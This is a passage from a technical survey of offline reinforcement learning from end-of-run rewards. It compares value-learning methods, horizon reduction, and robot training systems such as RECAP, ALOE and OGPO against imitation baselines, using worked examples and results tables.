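The *Bellman inverse coefficient*, $\chi_\mu(\sigma)$, has the same numerator. Its denominator is the average squared difference between the Bellman targets that $r$ and $r'$ produce, also summed over the steps. A large $\chi$ means that different rewards lead to almost the same targets, so errors in the reward are hard to detect while learning values.

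When rewards are summed, a difference in reward changes the Bellman target by the same amount, so $\chi=1$. In the all-success case, the target multiplies the reward by the chance that all remaining steps succeed. If each remaining step succeeds at least 90% of the time, that chance is at least 0.135 in a 20-step task, and $\chi$ is at most 55. If that minimum is only 50%, the upper limit on $\chi$ rises to almost 300 billion. Requiring every stage to succeed is much less of a problem for learning values when each stage is likely to succeed.

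The general version of OPAC needs a number of trajectories that grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and $\chi$, along with powers of the horizon and other factors. The rule must also make the score from any step onwards a linear function of the score from the next step onwards. Sums and products satisfy this, but a score equal to the highest reward in the run does not. If the last step always has the highest reward, that score also gives every run the same label, which hides the rewards completely and makes $\kappa$ infinite.

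Another of Ren and Xie's examples resembles a game that ends at the first mistake. The score adds up rewards up to and including the first that is zero or negative, and ignores the rest. A run with rewards of 1, 1 and −1 scores 1, and so does a run with ten rewards of 0.1. A learner can't tell from the label alone whether a run started well and then failed or made slow, steady progress. The stop signals in Gelo and colleagues' driving data avoid this ambiguity because the record ends where the violation occurred.

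The coefficients give sufficient conditions for learning, so a large value does not always mean that a problem is hard. Taken literally, $\kappa$ can be infinite even for ordinary sums, because a constant can move between steps without changing any total. Ren and Xie handle sums with a separate argument that gives the same bound as $\kappa=1$. Their framework also requires the rule to be known, so it does not cover a person's overall impression of a run.

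### Arbitrary scores, and labels on parts of a run

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) allow the reward to be any function of the whole trajectory and estimate it from comparisons. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose worst result across these functions is best.

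This generality requires stronger coverage. Their guarantee uses a coefficient that can be as large as $C_{traj}$, and they prove lower bounds showing that state-action coverage is not enough in general. The lock is a simple example, since it requires a number of runs of the same order as its trajectory coefficient. For a score with no known structure, the guarantees are therefore most useful for short tasks, or for data from a policy that already behaves much like the target.

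Another option is to collect a few labels per run. Suppose someone divides each run of the 20-step lock into four five-step segments and labels each segment by whether every step in it was right. A random run has a 1 in 32 chance of getting a given segment right. After 150 runs, there is a 97% chance that the data contain a success for every segment, and the learner can stitch the four successes together. With one label for the whole run, random runs would produce a success only about once in a million runs.

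Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* that the benefit of segments in online learning depends on the kind of label. They divide each run into $m$ equal segments and measure regret, the total return lost over $K$ runs compared with always using the best policy. The rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features.

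With binary labels, a segment with a higher total reward is more likely to get a 1, according to the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If per-step rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the regret in the worst case is at least of order

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right)d\sqrt{Km}$$

For $Hr_{\max}=10$, going from one segment to five reduces this by a factor of about 24. Long segments can have extreme totals. When they do, almost every label is the same, just as people almost always agree when one run is much better than another.

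When each label is a noisy sum of the segment's rewards, the number of segments, $m$, hardly matters. With known transitions, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ for any $m$, up to logarithmic factors. For binary labels, they also let the learner choose where to divide each run. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, so by this analysis an annotator would gain little from searching for better places to divide a run.

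Their learner can try new actions and collect labels for them, so these rates do not apply directly to a fixed dataset. The difference between the two kinds of label probably still applies, because it comes from how much information each label contains about the rewards. Dividing runs into segments should help most when each label is a yes or no, and least when it is a measured total.

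## Training value functions on a reward that comes only at the end

When the final state of a run shows whether it succeeded, the Bellman equation holds unchanged and there is no hidden reward to recover. The remaining difficulty is that information about the result has to reach decisions made hundreds or thousands of steps earlier, and it can weaken or pick up errors on the way.

### How a final reward moves backwards

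Temporal-difference (TD) learning fits the value of each recorded step to the reward at that step plus the estimated value of the next one. Suppose a successful run has 1,000 steps, with a reward of 1 at the end and every estimate starting at zero. In the first round of updates, only step 1,000 has a target above zero. In the second round, step 999 has one too, because the estimate for step 1,000 is no longer zero. Credit moves back one step per round, so the first action gets none until round 1,000.

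The delay in carrying the final reward back to early steps is tolerable on its own. To keep training stable, most programs take their targets from a slow copy of the network, which typically moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update and so lags about 200 updates behind it. At one lag per step, carrying the reward back through a thousand steps takes roughly 200,000 updates, and large experiments run for millions.

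Accumulated error is a bigger problem. Each target includes the error in the next step's estimate, and fitting the target adds a little more. If every step adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the estimate 1,000 steps before the end is wrong by 1, which is as large as the reward.

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 limits the build-up because it shrinks the inherited error at every step. It also shrinks the reward:

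| Discount factor | Value of the reward 1,000 steps earlier | Error, if each step adds 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting, the error is more than 2,000 times as large as the discounted reward. If the error were the same for every action in a state, it would not change which action the policy picks. But Q-learning uses the highest estimate at every step, so it tends to carry overestimates back to earlier steps.

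The same task can also be written with a reward of −1 for every step until the run succeeds. Without discounting, the value of a state is then minus the number of steps left, so it does not shrink toward zero far from success. Failure needs an extra penalty, or the policy with the highest return would be to fail early. If a success takes 3,000 steps, a run that fails at step 100 has a return of only −100 before the penalty, so the penalty must exceed 2,900 to make failure worse than success.

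### Learning from how each run ended

Monte Carlo estimates avoid the chain of updates. The target for each recorded step is the return the run went on to earn, so training is ordinary regression in which no target depends on another estimate. In the 1,000-step run, the first action's target includes the final reward from the start of training.

Monte Carlo targets are noisy because the target for an early action depends on everything that happened afterwards. They also estimate how well the policy that collected the data performs, which is the wrong quantity if the aim is to outperform it. Suppose a robot can grip a cup in two ways. After grip A, the recorded operators succeeded 30% of the time, although the best move they ever made from that position succeeds 95% of the time. After grip B, every move succeeds 60% of the time. The Monte Carlo values are 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, so B ranks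 higher. Q-learning ranks A higher, with a value of 0.95, because it assumes the policy will make the best move next.

A Monte Carlo value estimates the return from following the behaviour policy, so it misses improvements that depend on several better choices in a row. A policy that acts on these values can still outperform the behaviour policy, because it improves each choice while assuming that later choices stay the same. Improving further requires collecting new runs with the new policy and estimating the values again. SARSA, a form of TD learning that uses the recorded next action instead of the best one, has the same limit.

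### Keeping Q-learning close to the data

Besides the long chain of updates, offline Q-learning has the problem that the action with the highest estimated value may never appear in the data. Two standard algorithms address this in different ways.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the TD loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a)\Big]$$

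Here $\mu$ is the behaviour policy and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a state has two actions, both with an estimated value of 1, and the data contain only the first. The penalty is then $0.69\alpha$. Lowering the estimate for the unrecorded action to −2 reduces the penalty to $0.05\alpha$, so training pushes that estimate down unless the TD loss counteracts this. The penalty does not help rank the recorded actions, so their ranking still depends on the weak signal from the end of the run. The next section reports how much CQL's performance drops on sparsified data.

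Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, never evaluates an unrecorded action. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\kappa-\mathbf{1}(u<0)\right|u^2\,\right],\qquad u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The method then fits $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus $V$ at the next state. At $\kappa=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, as in SARSA. At $\kappa=0.9$, the loss for $V$ penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, $V$ is then 0.9, close to the value of the best actions.

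That small shortfall compounds over a long run. Suppose one wrong action loses the run, and nine in ten recorded actions are right. With $\kappa=0.9$, $V$ is about 0.988 times the value of the right action at each step. Over 1,000 steps, these factors multiply to about 0.000005, although a perfect policy would always succeed. The right action still has the higher value, but the gap is so small that ordinary fitting errors can hide it.

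### Taking longer steps

If the number of updates causes the trouble, an obvious remedy is to use fewer of them. A multi-step target adds up $n$ recorded rewards before it relies on an estimate:

$$y_t=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

With 50-step returns ($n=50$), the final reward reaches the value estimate for the first step of a 1,000-step run in 20 updates instead of 1,000. If each update adds an error of 0.001, the total error falls from 1 to 0.02.

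*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compares a Q-network trained with ordinary one-step targets to one trained with 64-step targets, on an artificial task with a chain of 256 to 4,096 states. The right action moves the agent forward one state, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step before the goal gives a reward of −1. As the chain got longer, the one-step network's success rate fell faster. Its value estimates were also much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

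The two networks had similar TD errors, which measure how well each network fits its own targets. A network can fit its targets well even when those targets have drifted from the true values. Anyone training offline can see the TD error but not the true values, so they could miss this drift.

Multi-step targets have a drawback, which is that they depend on every recorded action inside the window. If an operator makes a good first move but drops the cup 20 steps later, the target for the first move is too low. When the behaviour policy takes the right action 90% of the time, only about one 50-step window in 200 contains no mistake. Park and colleagues' artificial task avoided this problem, because the data for the 64-step network consisted of windows in which the actions were either all right or all wrong. The comparison is good evidence that errors build up along the chain, but it doesn't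 show how well a 64-step target works on ordinary data, where windows contain both right and wrong actions.

*Action chunking* removes the unfair blame by evaluating a sequence of actions together. The value function takes the state and the next $h$ actions as input, so it evaluates all the actions in the window. Robot policies often output commands in chunks anyway. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks for this reason, since its robot receives 50 commands a second and the only reward is a person's verdict at the end of the attempt. Success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%, but the robot kept attempting the task during training, so the result is evidence about chunks but not about learning from fixed data.

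*Hierarchical policies* use a high-level policy to pick a subgoal, such as where the cube should be in 50 steps, and a low-level policy to pick the actions that lead there. If values are also computed from subgoal to subgoal, this shortens the chain of value estimates. It also makes each policy simpler, because the low-level one selects actions for a nearby subgoal instead of a distant goal.

### Turning every run into a success at something

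A terminal reward is most useful when some runs earn it. If the data contain only 10,000 failed attempts to put a cube on a shelf, a value function trained on their rewards will be zero everywhere. Each attempt is still a good demonstration of how to put the cube where it ended up.

In goal relabelling, the policy and value function take a goal $g$ as an extra input, and training uses states that the runs reached as goals. Each run then provides many successes. A 1,000-step run contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier state and a later one, and any pair can serve as a start and a goal. Training also mixes in goals from other runs, so that the value function is also trained on goals that the current run did not reach.

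The method needs no human labels, but it works only for tasks that can be defined by a final state. A neatly folded shirt can be a goal, but folding it smoothly and carefully can't, because the final state doesn't show how the shirt was folded. Relabelling can also make a lucky outcome look repeatable. If a thrown ball bounces into a bin once in 50 attempts, relabelling that one run makes the throw look like a reliable way to reach the bin, unless training also includes the other 49 throws with the bin as their goal.

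### A billion steps on OGBench

OGBench is a public collection of simulated robot tasks and recorded behaviour for training policies to reach given goals. Park and colleagues used it to test whether more data would overcome a long horizon. They chose very hard tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze. Scripts that did not use the test goals generated up to a billion steps for each task, about 1,000 times the size of a typical offline dataset. Each recorded run lasted 1,000 steps, or 4,000 in the maze.

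They also removed other sources of difficulty. The policies received exact positions instead of camera images, and the goals did not require skills missing from the data. Each score came from 15 attempts at each of five goals, with four training runs per method.

The experiment compared four standard methods: behaviour cloning, IQL, a Q-learning method that penalises departures from recorded actions (SAC+BC), and contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which learns a form of Monte Carlo value. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task, even with a billion steps. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, took eight days to train and did not fix this. CRL did much better than the others in the maze, which fits the idea that TD errors were part of the problem.

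The same methods generally improved with data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons. That alone would be weak evidence about the horizon, because eight cubes also have far more possible arrangements than two. The tests that change only the method are more informative:

- **Multi-step targets** of 25 or 50 steps substantially improved SAC+BC on many of the tasks, with a network of the same size.
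- **Subgoals for behaviour cloning** helped on a different set of tasks, and made success possible with the eight cubes, where cloning without subgoals had failed.
- **SHARSA**, Park and colleagues' own method, shortens both horizons. It learns which subgoals the data contain, samples 32 of them, and picks the one with the highest SARSA value. Counting a variant that also selects among low-level actions, it was the only method with more than trivial success on all four tasks.

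Behaviour cloning uses neither rewards nor value estimates, so its failure with the eight cubes can't come from errors in a chain of value updates. Some of the difficulty that seems to come from late rewards comes from having to represent a long task in one policy.

Even SHARSA did not reach 100% on all the tasks, and it sometimes got worse with more data. Shortening the horizon also did not make up for having less data. With a million steps of data, all nine methods tested scored zero on the first four of the five eight-cube goals after a million training updates. Park and colleagues also tuned each method separately on each task, using the billion-step datasets. On the cubes, SAC+BC worked best when it was held to the recorded actions 100 times more weakly with multi-step targets than without them. Someone without a simulator could not have found that setting by trial runs.

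### What a shorter horizon can hide

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three structural ways in which shortening the horizon can prevent a learner from identifying the best policy.

A small example shows how action chunks can lower a policy's success rate. A robot stands before two doors. Only one is open, and it is the left one half the time. The robot can see which door is open only after its first step forward, and it needs a second step to go through. A policy that chooses one action at a time always succeeds, while a policy that commits to both steps in advance succeeds half the time.

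The loss would not show up in the recorded data. If the operators looked before choosing, every recorded chunk ended in success, whether it went left or right. A value function for two-step chunks would therefore assign both a value of 1. This estimate is wrong because the operators chose the second action in response to something the robot had not yet observed when the chunk began. Real robot data also contain such responses whenever an operator corrects a slip. Short chunks limit the loss, and so does carrying out only the first part of each chunk before choosing again.

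Value functions for chunks of actions also need data with better coverage. A value function for single actions needs each good action to appear somewhere in the data, while one for 50-action chunks needs good sequences of 50 actions to appear. As with whole trajectories, the chance that the behaviour policy produces a good sequence can fall exponentially with the sequence's length.

### RECAP: from a success label to a robot policy

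The largest real-world example of training from final outcomes comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. They trained it with a method called RECAP. A person labels each run as a success or a failure, and RECAP turns that label into a reward:

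$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

The two-armed robot gets 50 commands a second, so a 200-second attempt lasts 10,000 steps. A discount of 0.99 would shrink a reward at the end to about $2\times10^{-44}$ of its size. RECAP uses no discount, and it trains a 670-million-parameter network on Monte Carlo returns, rather than with TD learning, to predict how many steps remain until success. The network outputs a probability for each of 201 ranges of values, and the values are rescaled for each task so that long and short tasks are comparable.

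The next step is to work out which actions were better than usual. The *advantage* of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with what the value function expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}r_{t+i}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. When RECAP trains on a particular task, $N$ is 50, or one second. Suppose the value function expects 3,000 more steps, and one second later it expects 2,900. The advantage is $-50-2900+3000=50$, so that second of movement saved 50 steps compared with the recorded average. If the robot fumbles and the estimate rises to 3,100, the advantage is −150. One label at the end thus produces a judgement on every second of the run.

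RECAP then conditions the policy on the advantage. The model's text input includes "Advantage: positive" for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. The model learns to imitate all of these actions, each with its label. When the robot is working, the input always has the positive label.

Bayes' rule shows what this does. For an action $a$ in a given situation,

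$$\pi(a\mid\text{positive})=\pi_{\text{data}}(a)\cdot\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid a)}{P(\text{positive})}$$

Suppose the recorded policies chose an action 20% of the time, and it was labeled positive in 60% of those cases, compared with 30% across all actions. The conditioned policy will then choose it 40% of the time. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero, so the method has some built-in pessimism.

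The threshold controls how selective the policy is. About 30% of the data counted as positive in the first stage of training, and usually about 40% did in later rounds. For folding T-shirts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues cut the share to 10%. Actions from human corrections counted as positive whatever the value function predicted.

### How much of RECAP is offline

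RECAP has an offline stage followed by rounds of practice. In the offline stage, the value function and the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Amin and colleagues then fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task. In each practice round, the robot attempts the task, people label the outcomes and sometimes take over to correct a mistake, and the value function and the policy train again on all the data collected so far. This training is still offline because the dataset is fixed within each round, but each new dataset includes the current policy's mistakes.

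Amin and colleagues compared the results with those of the earlier imitation-trained models $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$ and of their own model at each stage. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The table shows what the rounds of practice added to the model trained only on the offline stage and the task demonstrations.

| Task and time limit | New robot runs | Change after practice |
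|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | Two rounds of 300, without corrections | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
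| Assemble, label and stack a box, 600 s | Two rounds of 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Box assembly first got slower, and improved only after the second round.

The offline stage helped, since a model trained with offline reinforcement learning and then on task demonstrations outperformed one trained with ordinary imitation throughout. But the large gains came after the robot had practised, so RECAP is mainly evidence for repeated offline training with fresh data. This is expected, because Monte Carlo values allow one step of improvement over the recorded behaviour, after which further improvement requires new runs.

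The new data alone were also not enough. On T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used the same robot data to train the policy in two other ways. One was AWR, which imitates high-advantage actions more strongly, and the other was PPO, a widely used online algorithm that they adapted. Neither improved much on the model from before the practice rounds. The AWR policy reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the AWR policy started from a model without RECAP's offline stage. Amin and colleagues also did not test simple imitation of the successful new runs, which would have shown how much the value function added.

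A further experiment tried to remove one mistake. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 runs, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this worked without any human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the success labels alone.

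### ALOE: whose value does the estimate describe?

After several rounds of data collection, a robot's dataset contains demonstrations, human corrections, and attempts by several old versions of the policy. A Monte Carlo value averages over all of them. *ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this average can mislead the current policy.

Suppose a robot is packing a phone and the phone sticks halfway into its case. In 100 recorded runs that reached this position, 20 recovered. The newest policy recovers 80% of the time, but the position's Monte Carlo value is still 0.2, so an action that leads there looks much worse than it now is. Human corrections cause the opposite error. If a person rescued most of the stuck phones, the position gets a high value even though the robot cannot rescue them itself.

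ALOE therefore returns to TD learning. Its value function rates chunks of 50 actions, and the target for each chunk uses an action chunk sampled from the *current* policy at the next state:

$$y_t=\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}+\gamma^h\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s_{t+h},\mathbf a')\right]$$

with $h=50$. Because the current policy may propose chunks that the data barely cover, ALOE trains two value estimates and uses the lower one when it updates the policy. The update itself gives recorded actions more weight when they rate above the policy's average, as in AWR.

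Yang and colleagues tested it on two-armed robots, starting from a policy that had learned from 50 to 150 demonstrations per task. Each round of practice continued until the robot and its human helpers had completed 50 successful runs, or about 100 for phone assembly. The comparison methods were imitation of successful runs, AWR with Monte Carlo values, and, for one task, a version of RECAP. These are the final success rates, in percent, over 60 attempts:

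| Task | Imitation | AWR | RECAP | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 43.3 | 65.0 | not tested | 80.0 |
| Folding laundry | 43.0 | 52.2 | not tested | 58.7 |
| Sorting products | 82.0 | 80.0 | not tested | 87.0 |
| Placing phone accessories | 55.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

With 60 attempts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 to 6 points. The lead over AWR is clearest for the phone accessories, at 15 points. In laundry folding and sorting, chance could explain the difference. When sorting products, AWR did no better than plain imitation.

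ALOE's 25-point lead over RECAP is large, but Yang and colleagues tested their own version of RECAP. They built it on the older $\pi_{0.5}$ model, left out RECAP's offline stage, and counted only the top 10% of advantages and the human corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues usually counted about 40%. The result supports ALOE's value estimates in this setup, but it doesn't show how ALOE would compare with the full RECAP system.

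Results were better with longer action chunks. In phone packing, one-step TD learning gave 52.9 completions an hour and a 70% success rate, while 50-action chunks gave 83.3 and 85%. The evidence on pessimism is less clear. On unfamiliar objects, taking the lower of two value estimates gave 70% success, using a single estimate gave 60%, and averaging two gave 45%. Some of this spread is probably noise, because there is no obvious reason why averaging two estimates should be worse than using one.

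Yang and colleagues also checked how well each value function predicted the returns of the current policy's runs. The ordinary correlation was 0.96 for ALOE and 0.76 for Monte Carlo values, but the rank correlations were almost equal, at 0.93 and 0.91. Monte Carlo values therefore put situations in nearly the right order but predicted the size of the differences less well. Neither type of correlation directly tests the main claim, which is about ranking different actions in the same situation.

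ALOE's discount also limits how early in a run its value estimates can reflect the outcome. Its formula multiplies future rewards by 0.99 for each command, and there are 30 commands a second. Placing the phone accessories takes about 80 seconds, or 2,400 commands, and the failure penalty equals the average run length in commands. At 500 commands (about 17 seconds) before the end, the value is roughly −115 if the run will fail and −99 if it will succeed. At 1,000 commands before the end, the two values differ by about 0.1. ALOE can therefore link a failure to the movements shortly before it, which suits precise insertion, but hardly to an early choice that causes trouble a minute later.

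### OGPO: rewards for intermediate goals

ALOE and RECAP both depend on new data from robots that keep practising. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains only on fixed data and adds intermediate goals to shorten the distance to the reward.

OGPO cuts each recorded run wherever the gripper opens or closes, since these moments usually mark the end of a stage such as grasping or placing. It labels every segment of a successful run as having reached its goal. For a failed run, a vision-language model classifies each segment as a success or failure from its first, middle and last frames, so a run in which the robot grasps a bowl correctly and then drops it can still supply a good example of grasping.

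Each completed segment earns a progress reward, spread evenly over its steps, and a bonus at the end. A failed segment earns no progress reward and ends with a penalty. Every step also incurs a small penalty. OGPO trains a value function on these rewards with multi-step TD targets, then trains the policy to imitate high-advantage actions more strongly, alongside ordinary imitation of the successful runs. OGPO uses the goals only to compute rewards, so the finished policy needs just the usual images and instruction.

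Spreading the reward evenly within a segment works like the uniform redistribution described earlier and cannot show which movement made a grasp succeed. But it does provide a reward every few seconds, so a good grasp gets credit even if the run fails later.

The tests used two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, LIBERO and MetaWorld, and compared OGPO with imitation and with PPO, which practised in the simulator. Success rates are in percent:

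| Test and starting model | Imitation | OGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 77.1 with few demonstrations, 96.9 with the full set | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| LIBERO, long tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 43.9 with few demonstrations, 92.4 with the full set | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| MetaWorld, 50 tasks, $\pi_0$ | 50.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| MetaWorld, 50 tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 43.8 | 67.2 | not reported |

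On LIBERO, OGPO started from the policy trained on few demonstrations and gained 20 points. But the paper does not report how many demonstrations OGPO itself used, or where its failed runs came from. If OGPO had access to the full set, it is fairer to compare it with imitation trained on that set, which it beats by only 0.2 points. The MetaWorld results are stronger evidence. There, OGPO gained 23 to 30 points over imitation and, for $\pi_0$, achieved most of the benefit of online practice.

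OGPO also helped policies cope with some disturbances during a run. Gao and colleagues interfered with LIBERO runs for 20 steps at a time. When they reversed the gripper's commands, the success rate was 87.7% with OGPO and 76.8% with full imitation. When they disturbed the commands at random, the rates were 96.2% and 86.6%. OGPO did not help when the camera moved, scoring 61.5% against 62.8% for imitation. This pattern makes sense because rewards for intermediate goals can teach a policy to grasp again after a slip, but not to interpret an unfamiliar view.

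Gao and colleagues did not test OGPO on a physical robot or compare it with RECAP. Its gripper rule suits only tasks whose stages begin and end with a grasp or a release, so it could not divide a task such as wiping a table with a cloth that the robot holds throughout. The balance between imitation and reinforcement learning also needs tuning. Across seven settings of that balance, success on one group of LIBERO tasks ranged from 79.6% to 92.3%, and finding the best setting required trials in the simulator.

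## Imitating high-scoring trajectories, and what is lost when per-step rewards are removed

A policy can also learn from final scores without estimating values, by imitating the trajectories that scored well. This needs only one score per trajectory. The score doesn't have to be a sum of per-step rewards, because it is only used to separate better trajectories from worse ones.

### Copying the best runs

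*Filtered behaviour cloning* discards every trajectory except the successful ones, or those in the top few per cent by return. It then trains a policy to predict the recorded actions in the set that remains, $\mathcal D_{\text{best}}$, by minimising

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal D_{\text{best}}}\sum_{h}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, so it avoids the accumulated errors of TD learning.

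The policy can outperform the data because good actions are more common in successful runs than in the data as a whole. Suppose 100 recorded runs reach the same position above a cup. Half use grip A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half use grip B, which succeeds 20% of the time. That gives 30 successes with A and 10 with B, so a policy that imitates the successes chooses A 75% of the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 40% in the data. A policy that compared the two grips' success rates would always choose A and succeed 60% of the time.

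### Asking for a target return

Filtering throws away most of the data. A *return-conditioned policy* trains on all of it by taking the return as an extra input. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) gives an early version of the argument for this, which is that a run with a mediocre return is still a perfect demonstration of how to get that return.

The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Decision Transformer*. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The input covers the last $K$ steps, with three items for each:

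$$\hat R_{t-K+1},\,s_{t-K+1},\,a_{t-K+1},\;\ldots,\;\hat R_t,\,s_t\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{H}r_{t'}$$

The *return-to-go*, $\hat R_t$, is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of the recorded run. The network learns to predict the next action, $a_t$, from this sequence. For continuous actions, such as commands to a robot's joints, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

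The policy's final return is unknown while it is running, so the user supplies a target return instead. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the target. If the target is 3,600 and the robot has received 600 so far, the next input is 3,000. If the only reward is a single score at the end, the return-to-go equals that score at every step, and the target stays the same throughout the run.

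Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that return-conditioned learning produces from unlimited data. Its formula is the one given earlier for RECAP, with the target return in place of the positive label, so actions that led to that return more often than average become more likely. With a success label and a target of 1, this is the policy filtered cloning learns, which would choose grip A 75% of the time.

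### The same runs with late rewards

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL, the value-based method that penalises unrecorded actions, and with plain behaviour cloning. On D4RL's running and hopping tasks, they trained the first two methods with the original per-step rewards and again with sparsified rewards. On Robomimic, they used data from partly trained policies, with either per-step rewards or a success label. The states and actions were the same under both kinds of reward. Each figure averages five training runs, and plain cloning has one column because it ignores rewards.

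| Data | CQL, per-step | CQL, late | Decision Transformer, per-step | Decision Transformer, late | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL medium | 67.1 | 43.9 | 63.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 78.4 | 49.0 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 14.6 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 105.4 | 29.4 | 103.6 | 103.2 | 47.7 |
| **D4RL average** | 83.6 | 40.8 | 77.5 | 76.6 | 38.7 |
| Robomimic, lifting a cube | 68.4 | 60.0 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 59.2 |
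| Robomimic, moving a can | 2.0 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 55.2 |
| **Robomimic average** | 35.2 | 30.0 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 57.2 |

When rewards were sparsified on D4RL, CQL lost half its score and the Decision Transformer lost about one point. The Decision Transformer's small loss is expected, because sparsifying moves the rewards within each run without changing their total, so good runs can still be distinguished by their totals.

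Bhargava and colleagues think CQL did worse because it had to carry the reward back over more steps. Part of the drop in performance may instead come from making the rewards sparse, which can break the Markov property. The state doesn't include the step number, so the same pose can receive a reward of zero in the middle of one run and several thousand at the end of another.

The discount factor probably made this worse. Omori and colleagues, who reused these settings, list a discount of 0.99 for CQL, which reduces a total reward of 3,600 given at the end of a 1,000-step run to about 0.16 at the start. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Adding the step number and the total reward so far to the state would make the sparsified reward Markovian again, and would show how much of the loss comes from the delay.

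The effect of the late reward on CQL also varied a lot between tasks. CQL's score fell from 83.8 to 19.3 on Walker2d-medium but rose slightly on Hopper-medium, from 70.5 to 73.9. Chen and colleagues had earlier made the same conversion on Hopper and reported CQL scores of 5.2 on the medium data and 2.0 on medium-replay, where Bhargava and colleagues got 73.9 and 83.1. With differences this large on the same task, the implementation of CQL may matter as much as the timing of the reward.

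Maze2D is a cleaner test in one respect, because its sparse and dense rewards are both Markovian. CQL's score fell from 49.6 with dense rewards to 19.9 with sparse ones, so a sparse reward can hurt it badly even when it is Markovian. The Decision Transformer's score also fell, from 27.9 to 6.7. The maze's sparse reward is given only at the target, so a run that came close gets no credit. Unlike moving all of a run's reward to its end, this changes the runs' totals. The Decision Transformer works well with delayed rewards, but it still needs totals that separate better runs from worse ones.

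The Robomimic results are weak evidence about late rewards. CQL's 5-point drop is within the variation between training runs, and CQL almost never moved the can even with per-step rewards. On average it did worse than plain behavior cloning, so something other than reward timing was limiting its performance.

### Filtered cloning does as well

Bhargava and colleagues did not include filtered cloning in their main comparison. Omori and colleagues added it in 2025, keeping the top 10% of trajectories by return on sparsified D4RL data and only the successful trajectories on Robomimic. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data. The Robomimic figures are success rates.

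| Data | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Filtered Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL medium | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 |
| **D4RL average** | 75.4 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
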